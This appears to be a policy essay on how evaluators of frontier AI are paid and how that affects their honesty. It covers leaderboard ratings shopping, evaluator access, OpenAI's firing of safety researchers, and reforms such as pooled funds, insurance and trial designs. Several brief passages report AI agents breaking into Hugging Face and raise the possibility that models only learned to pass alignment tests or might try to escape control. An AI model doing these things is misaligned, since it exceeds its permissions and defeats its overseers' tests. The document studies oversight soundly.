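Ratings shopping can work even with a single honest evaluator, if a developer has it test many versions of a model and publishes only the best score. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who documented that Meta privately tested 27 variants there before it released Llama 4. In their simulations, testing 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points. The leaderboard's scale is similar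 to chess ratings, so a model with a 50-point lead over another would win about 57% of the votes between them.

Some of that gain may be real, because variants differ and a developer can reasonably release the one users like best. But even if all 27 variants were equally good, luck alone would make the highest score about 2 standard deviations too high on average.

Meta took many models to a single evaluator, so its case isn't evidence that developers switch to more lenient evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard contract terms as a precaution against companies shopping for favourable auditors. Outsiders would struggle to spot such a switch because developers don't have to disclose which evaluators they turned down or why.

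### Has criticism cost evaluators their access?

METR has kept its access to OpenAI and Anthropic after criticising them or exposing their problems. In August 2026 it published a detailed account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and in November OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR. Anthropic announced METR's employee-level access five days before the critical October review came out, and it had probably read a draft by then.

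METR may be a misleading example, however, because it is the best-known evaluator and the press would notice if a developer dropped it. SecureBio has less protection. Reuters reported that Anthropic would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after SecureBio finished reviewing one chapter of the August risk report. SecureBio may be candid, but it has a reason to wonder how a harsh review would affect Anthropic's decision.

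Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor has to ask whether its business will dry up if it writes an unfavourable report. If there are no recorded cases of evaluators losing access, that could therefore mean that developers tolerate criticism, or that evaluators have already softened their reports for fear of losing business.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

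Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing.

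Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The researchers called the company's explanation a pretext and said OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders.

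OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of breaking its rules on sensitive information and denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI did not explain what else had happened.

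Without those details, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, but it can also use a vague rule against someone who is too frank. In a post that CNBC quoted, Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. He also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR. The November agreement shows that the work continued, but METR had lost its main contact at the company.

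### Narrow tests, but wider than before

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance. It places the best practice of early 2026 at the lowest level, where evaluators still rely heavily on what the developer tells them. At the highest level, an evaluator could rule out serious deception by the developer, but nobody yet knows how to do this in practice.

METR's single training run at OpenAI and SecureBio's four days with the Astra model fit the prediction that developers set the limits on evaluations. Such limits can make a report more reassuring even if the evaluator is strict. For example, an evaluator that wanted to run 40 tests but had time for only ten might find two serious problems and miss six others.

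The limits on evaluators' access have widened over time, though. When METR (2025) first reviewed one of Anthropic's reports on sabotage by its models, it worked from drafts and from extra evidence that Anthropic supplied in writing and in conversation. A year later it had employee-level access and a large body of internal data. Game-theoretic models in which the auditee pays do not predict this change, which followed the Hugging Face break-in, a resignation at Anthropic and growing public alarm. Outside pressure can evidently lead developers to accept more scrutiny, but they still decide how much to allow.

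### A simulated leaderboard that charges fees

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, by researchers at Stanford and the University of British Columbia, simulates what might happen if an evaluator earned its income from developers. The simulation has six AI developers, one evaluator, a regulator, funders, a news outlet and 51 groups of users, and it runs for 40 rounds, each representing a month. Fixed rules determine the developers' choices in one version, while language models play the developers, the regulator and the funders in the other.

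The researchers compared ordinary runs with runs in which the evaluator became a business. In the business runs, developers could pay to submit several versions of a model and have only the best score count. Paying developers also got early hints about how new tests would be scored, and some had extra money from a parent company to spend on submissions.

The two versions gave opposite results on whether this would help a few developers dominate the market, and neither result is strong enough to establish an effect. The researchers measured dominance with an index that adds up the squares of the firms' market shares, giving 0.5 for two equal firms and 1 for a monopoly. Across 30 rule-based runs, the index rose by an average of 0.041, but chance alone would produce a change that large about one time in five. In two runs with language models, it fell by 0.029.

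In both language-model runs, the paid arrangement slightly widened the gap between published scores and users' satisfaction. The developer Apex gained about 8 percentage points of market share while spending a smaller part of its budget on safety. The researchers say Apex gained because it was well placed to use the extra submissions and early information, not because it was safer.

The simulated evaluator measures each submission honestly, so the inflation comes from choosing the best of many scores, not from leniency. The runs also combine fees, repeated submissions and early information, so their effects cannot be separated. The model leaves out competition between evaluators and an evaluator's reputation, two of the main influences on honesty in the earlier theory.

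A simulation like this can show that a mechanism could work and suggest what to measure in a real market. The researchers call it a hypothesis generator and warn against reading its numbers as forecasts. This one suggests checking whether a leaderboard's scores become less useful to customers after it starts charging for submissions.

### Which conditions favour honest reports?

An evaluator with only a few possible clients has more to lose by offending one of them. METR lists five companies it has tried out risk assessments with: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A commercial evaluator that depended on those five for its income would be less able to risk losing a client than a garage with thousands of customers.

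Rare failures also make it hard to catch an evaluator that was too reassuring. Suppose an evaluator puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% for each of ten models, but the true chance is 5%. The chance that none of the ten causes one is still 60%, and the evaluator would then appear to have been right. Break-ins and other smaller incidents come to light sooner, so reputation should work better for evaluators that make specific predictions about them.

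In theory, a second evaluator could check the first one's report without waiting for a disaster, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat. But *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Developers report results from alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Two honest evaluators could therefore reach different conclusions, and nobody could tell which was lenient. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, an accurate finding can also become misleading within days or weeks because models change.

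On all these points AI evaluation looks more like the rating of complex mortgage securities than of corporate bonds, so the theory would predict a large bias. METR's independence from fees should reduce that bias. Its donors pay it to examine risks, and many of them would probably object if they found it going easy on developers. It therefore has less to gain from leniency, and more to lose, than an evaluator that depends on developers' fees.

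Donors can create a different bias. Leicht argues that media attention rewards evaluators for dramatic findings about what a model can do, and a donor who fears AI might reward such findings too. But METR twice reported that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, which an evaluator that only wanted to cause alarm would not do. We can still learn little from METR's record about how an evaluator paid by the developer, such as Accenture, would behave.

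### Can an honest evaluation still help the developer?

Some critics in the AI safety movement object to the whole arrangement, even when evaluators are honest. They argue that a developer can cite outside tests as proof of responsibility while remaining free to ignore the results. They also argue that evaluation wrongly puts the burden of proof on outsiders, because the developer carries on unless one of them can show that a particular model is dangerous. The tests may also take up money and talented people that could otherwise go towards campaigning for binding rules.

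Leicht, writing when OpenAI's o1 was new, makes a related argument that people can get used to alarming test results. If a result reveals a serious present danger, evaluators should urge the developer not to release the model. But when it only points to a risk from later models, dramatic publicity exaggerates the danger and makes the next warning easier to dismiss. Sceptics gain another reason to ignore evaluators each time a developer releases a model after an alarming test and no harm is visible.

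Defenders of evaluation reply that legislators are more likely to require tests if the tests already exist and somebody can run them. The state audit laws of 2026 lend this some support, although none of them automatically blocks a release after a bad result. Evaluators can also tell the public things that only developers would otherwise know, as METR did with the pace of research at Anthropic.

The objection about the burden of proof depends partly on what evaluators ask. If an evaluator asks only whether it found a danger, the developer is free to proceed whenever the tests are too weak to find one. In its October review, METR also asked whether Anthropic's evidence was good enough to support its claim of low risk, which puts some of the burden back on the company. Leicht would go further and have test results lead to a clear recommendation, from no release to unrestricted release. He suggests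 a neutral body could issue it if evaluators felt the decision was outside their role.

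## Which other ways of paying AI evaluators would work better?

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of the legislators behind California's new audit laws, pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditing can turn into rubber-stamping when evaluators compete for these contracts. It calls for progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026, but found little empirical evidence on how well they work and does not recommend a particular one.

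A mild remedy would limit how much of an evaluator's income can come from one client. In financial auditing, the usual warning level is 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. An evaluator that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay below 15%, and METR has tried out risk assessments with only five. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore suggests that AI may need a higher limit, though that would give less protection.

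Other arrangements take some of the developer's powers away. The table shows who would hold each power. In each arrangement, whoever chooses the evaluator also decides whether to renew it, so those two powers share a column.

| Arrangement | Chooses and renews | Pays | Decides on access | Controls publication | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee-pays | Developer | Developer | Developer | Mostly the developer | Leniency |
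| Compulsory pooled fund | Committee | Fund, from compulsory fees | Arbitrator, if there is a dispute | Fixed rules | Captured administrator |
| Voluntary pooled fund | Fund | Fund, from developers' contributions | Developer | Depends on the agreement | Developers stop contributing |
| Insurance | Insurer, which the developer chooses | Insurer, from premiums | Insurer, as a condition of cover | Insurer and developer, unless the law requires disclosure | Losses too large for the insurer to pay |
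| Government | Public agency | Taxpayers | Developer, unless a law compels it | Agency | Political pressure and lost expertise |
| Customers | Customer | Customer | Developer | Customer | Neglect of harm to outsiders |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors | Developer | Evaluator, within its access agreement | Lost access or unstable funding |

### A fund that developers must pay into

Kalkar and colleagues give the most detailed plan for a pooled fund. It would work as follows:

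1. A law requires developers to pay a fee in advance. The fee rises with the amount of evaluation work their systems are likely to need.
2. An oversight body decides which evaluators are qualified and reviews the quality of their work.
3. A separately governed administrator runs the fund. Neither developers nor evaluators have a role in governing it.
4. Qualified evaluators bid for each job by submitting a plan that sets out the question, the methods and the evidence they need.
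5. A committee whose members serve fixed terms chooses among the bids that are technically good enough, or rotates the work among those evaluators.
6. The administrator pays the evaluator in stages, for instance when it finishes collecting data, hands over evidence that others can inspect and submits its final report.

To be paid, an evaluator must use certified staff and either follow its plan or justify any changes. It earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. This avoids the false alarms that bounties can encourage, but a thorough evaluator earns the same fee as one that does the minimum its plan allows. The scheme therefore relies on the oversight body to reward good work. That body would review some evaluations at random, along with high-stakes ones and those that drew credible complaints, and the committee would consider the reviews when assigning later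 jobs.

Part of the fund would go into a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. The administrator would not see the findings, which would make it harder to reward evaluators for pleasing developers.

The plan also covers evaluators' access, which most payment reforms leave to the developer. If a company objects to a request for information, it must propose an alternative, and an arbitrator can make a binding decision. If evidence is still missing, the evaluator can report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so a company cannot pass by withholding information. Fixed rules, rather than the developer, would determine who sees the report.

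Developers could still regain some control by objecting to evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues would allow objections only for a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications. But if five evaluators qualify for a job and the committee upholds a developer's objections to four of them, the developer has in effect chosen the fifth.

The committee itself is a larger risk, because it would assign every evaluation. Under the menu-auction model, developers could share the cost of influencing it, even if none would find that worthwhile alone. The committee might also be hard to fill, because few people understand frontier AI and have no ties to developers. Most of the bodies in the plan do not exist yet.

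### Where control can return

The U.S. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron, shows that compulsory fees can work. Public companies and securities dealers must pay the board, which can take legal action if they don't. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board's funding. But the fees pay for the body that inspects auditors, and each company still hires its own auditor. Similarly, if a pooled fund for AI paid only for oversight, developers would still hire their own evaluators.

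Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the U.S. Food and Drug Administration's reviews of new medicines. The companies cannot take their applications to a more lenient agency, but they run the clinical trials that produce much of the evidence the agency reviews. An AI evaluator that only reviewed a developer's own tests would also depend on evidence from the company it was evaluating. Fees can also give an industry influence over an agency's budget, especially if the agency needs the industry's support to renew the fees.

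Meta set up a trust to pay for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. The trust is irrevocable and started with $130 million for six years, or about $22 million a year. It holds the board members' contracts, and a separate group of trustees must agree before anyone can end one, so Meta can't dismiss a member for an unwelcome decision. The board as a whole is less protected, because it needs new money once the trust runs low, and Kalkar and colleagues note that it depends entirely on Meta for this.

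In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a bank or other firm by an outside expert. The firm always pays, but either the firm or the regulator may appoint the expert. A similar rule for AI would not need a fund to pay evaluators, and a regulator could order a review when it distrusted a developer's usual evaluator.

### A voluntary fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, proposed a fund that would not need a new law. AI companies would each contribute about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. Companies that spend $19 billion to $100 billion would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie compare with the audit fees of large American companies. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, rotate them after a set period and provide a protected channel for reporting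 interference. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI companies, would bring in the first money. The fund could then start quickly, but any company could leave, or threaten to leave, after a harsh report. As with Meta's trust, the threat would be to the fund rather than to any one evaluator. If six contributors provided all the money in equal shares, losing one would cut the fund's income by about 17%. That is less dangerous than an evaluator losing its only client, but the fund's administrator might still steer work away from evaluators that annoyed contributors.

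The fund would also be small compared with the direct contracts that developers now sign. Anthropic's share of its arrangement with Accenture would average $200 million a year, four times as much as even a $50 million contribution to the fund. Unless companies agreed to stop hiring evaluators directly, the fund's evaluators could lose staff to better-paid rivals that developers chose.

### Insurers with their own money at stake

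*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay by the law professor Gabriel Weil (AI Frontiers, July 2026), proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. The insurer would assess the developer's risks itself or hire an evaluator to do so. If it underestimated the risk, it would have to pay the resulting claims, and if it overestimated the risk, it would charge too much and lose the developer's business. An evaluator would keep the insurer's business by being accurate. The developer could still shop for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would lose money on the policy.

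Insurers have played this role before. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, which had to pay when buildings burned. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association that inspected and insured steam boilers. It grew into TÜV, which now tests cars and medical devices.

An insurer has a financial reason to care only about losses it would have to pay. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a developer that owes nothing for the harm it causes has nothing to insure.

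The insurer's capital sets another limit. Suppose an insurer can pay at most $1 billion. One flaw in an AI system has a 10% chance of causing a $500 million loss, so missing it would cost the insurer $50 million on average. Another has a 0.1% chance of causing a $100 billion loss. The expected harm is $100 million, but the insurer's expected loss is only 0.1% of $1 billion, or $1 million. The insurer would therefore spend up to $50 million to find the first flaw but at most $1 million to find the second, even though the second has twice the expected harm.

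Weil accepts that premiums will not reflect the most extreme risks. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep public oversight of the risks they cannot cover. He argues that many precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security and closer monitoring of AI agents, also reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, is more hopeful about insuring against rare disasters. With few past losses to learn from, insurers have to model how accidents might happen, monitor their clients and insist on safeguards. Trout notes that by the 1970s nuclear insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which was roughly right, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, so he has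 an interest in the argument. The nuclear case suggests that insurers can estimate rare risks well, but it doesn't solve the problem of limited capital, because an insurer that can pay only $1 billion loses the same amount in a $10 billion disaster as in a $100 billion one.

Insurance can also make developers less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when the insurer's monitoring outweighs this effect. He favours compulsory cover for catastrophic risks, provided by a specialised insurer, and would ban "pure captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A developer with a captive would again control its own evaluator.

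Trout prefers a mutual insurer, which the developers would own together. No single developer would control its board, and each would help pay for the others' accidents. The members would therefore bear some of the harm that fell only on the public in the menu-auction example, up to the amount the mutual could pay.

Today's insurance market provides far less cover than this. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that specialist AI policies are limited to $25 million to $50 million per client. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover in total. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds for a single legal settlement. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Insurers also worry that a fault in one widely used model could lead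 to thousands of claims at once.

Several proposals would put more money at stake on the assessments. Weil suggests that all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them causes, as American nuclear operators do. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds, in which investors put up money in advance as collateral against a disaster. Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure developers and charge them a fee for each training run based on its risk. But to set this fee, the government would need much of the technical expertise that private insurance was supposed to make unnecessary.

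An insurer may also prefer to keep bad findings secret. After some cyberattacks, insurers have supplied lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the client, because the findings could be evidence of negligence. This can reduce what the insurer pays but leave the security weakness unfixed, so Trout supports laws that require disclosure.

### Evaluators on the public payroll

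A government can choose evaluators itself and pay them from taxes. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, so a public evaluator can be larger than most private ones. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares ways of developing new tests. It finds that public bodies offer independence and can use classified information, for example about dangerous germs, but need a lot of money and do little to build expertise outside government. Grants to private groups encourage experiments but give the government less control over quality. The paper favors a bigger role for public bodies where neither developers nor private evaluators have a strong enough incentive to prevent the harm a test is meant to detect.

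Publicly funded evaluators face political risk. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) cites industry sources as saying that the Trump administration had "sidelined" the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An evaluator that depends on a yearly budget may avoid findings that embarrass the government, which may want its country's AI companies to succeed.

Public agencies also struggle to hire. Hatheway notes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, where pay is much higher. Public funding means developers no longer pay the evaluator, but it would take a law to end their control over access. The American centre tests models under voluntary agreements, so developers can still decide what it sees.

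### Customers and donors

Large businesses could refuse to buy AI systems that haven't been independently audited. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, told Kahn that such buyers may want assurance that models work as promised and carry no hidden risks. A customer that pays for the audit has good reason to want accurate findings about its own use of the system.

Customers have less reason to pay for tests of harm to other people. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to test their products, and Weil argues that this works because a faulty toaster usually hurts the person who bought it. An AI agent, however, might attack a company that has no connection with the developer or the user. Each customer would also rather read an audit that another customer had bought than pay for one.

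Even a government customer can have too little access. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor general asked for that data, the agency failed to provide it completely and on time, which delayed later audits. Audits by customers may be most useful as a check on evaluators that developers pay, much as an investor-paid agency seems to have made Standard & Poor's more careful.

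Donations allow an evaluator to refuse developers' money, but donors may have interests of their own. The nonprofit institute that Brundage founded to promote AI audits has received money from the AI Underwriting Company, which would gain if governments made AI insurance compulsory. It also accepts donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, as long as they are not executives. Brundage says these donors know where the problems are and want more accountability. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable to support a large evaluation industry. Donations also don't prevent a developer from denying an evaluator access.

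### A trial that separates the reforms

Of these arrangements, a pooled fund has the most experimental support, though only from pollution audits. The Gujarat reforms, which included a central pool, cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the experiment did not show which change mattered. Kalkar and colleagues would replace Gujarat's random assignment with a committee and its accuracy bonuses with milestone payments. Neither substitute has been tested in a comparable trial, nor has payment by insurers, customers or donors.

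A trial could separate three of the Gujarat reforms by combining them in every possible way:

- **Payment:** Half the companies pay their evaluator directly. A fund pays for the rest.
- **Assignment:** Half the companies choose their evaluator from a list of qualified ones. A lottery assigns the rest.
- **Back-checks:** Half the evaluators know that a second team will repeat 30% of evaluations, and that they will lose future work if they missed something serious without good reason. The rest expect no repeat tests.

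This gives eight groups. Every evaluator would get the same fee and the same access, so differences in fees or access could not explain the results. The trial should last at least two years to give companies time to replace evaluators, because a company that chooses its evaluator can punish a strict one only by replacing it.

To measure accuracy, researchers would have a second team re-examine the systems in all eight groups after the evaluators had reported. They would count false passes, where the evaluator approved a system in which the second team found a serious problem. Honest evaluators will sometimes disagree, but the random draw should spread those disagreements evenly across the groups. Researchers could also measure evaluators' skill beforehand by giving them systems with planted flaws.

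Suppose 30% of evaluations are false passes without a reform and 15% with it. A trial of 240 companies, with 30 in each group, would have about an 80% chance of detecting that difference for each reform. Each comparison would use all the companies, 120 with the reform and 120 without it. The trial would need to be larger if the same evaluators handled many companies, because reports by the same evaluator would tend to be similar.

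The earlier example of two laboratories predicts that a fund will change little while companies still choose their evaluators, and that a lottery will help even if companies pay. The test of the fund would compare only companies that choose their evaluators, with 60 paying directly and 60 paying through the fund. A comparison of that size could reliably detect a fall in false passes from 30% to 10% but would probably miss a fall to 20%, so finding no difference would not prove that how evaluators are paid is unimportant.

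There are too few frontier developers for a trial of this size. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's model releases at about two months, so six developers would take almost seven years to produce 240 releases. Researchers could instead recruit companies that sell AI products such as hiring software or tutoring software for schools. Such a trial would reveal more about evaluators' incentives than about how to test for catastrophic risks, because a second team testing for those risks might not know the right answer either.

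Frontier developers could still try the cheapest part, random assignment, themselves. A developer that already works with several qualified evaluators could have an outsider randomly choose which of them examines each new model, and keep paying them as before.
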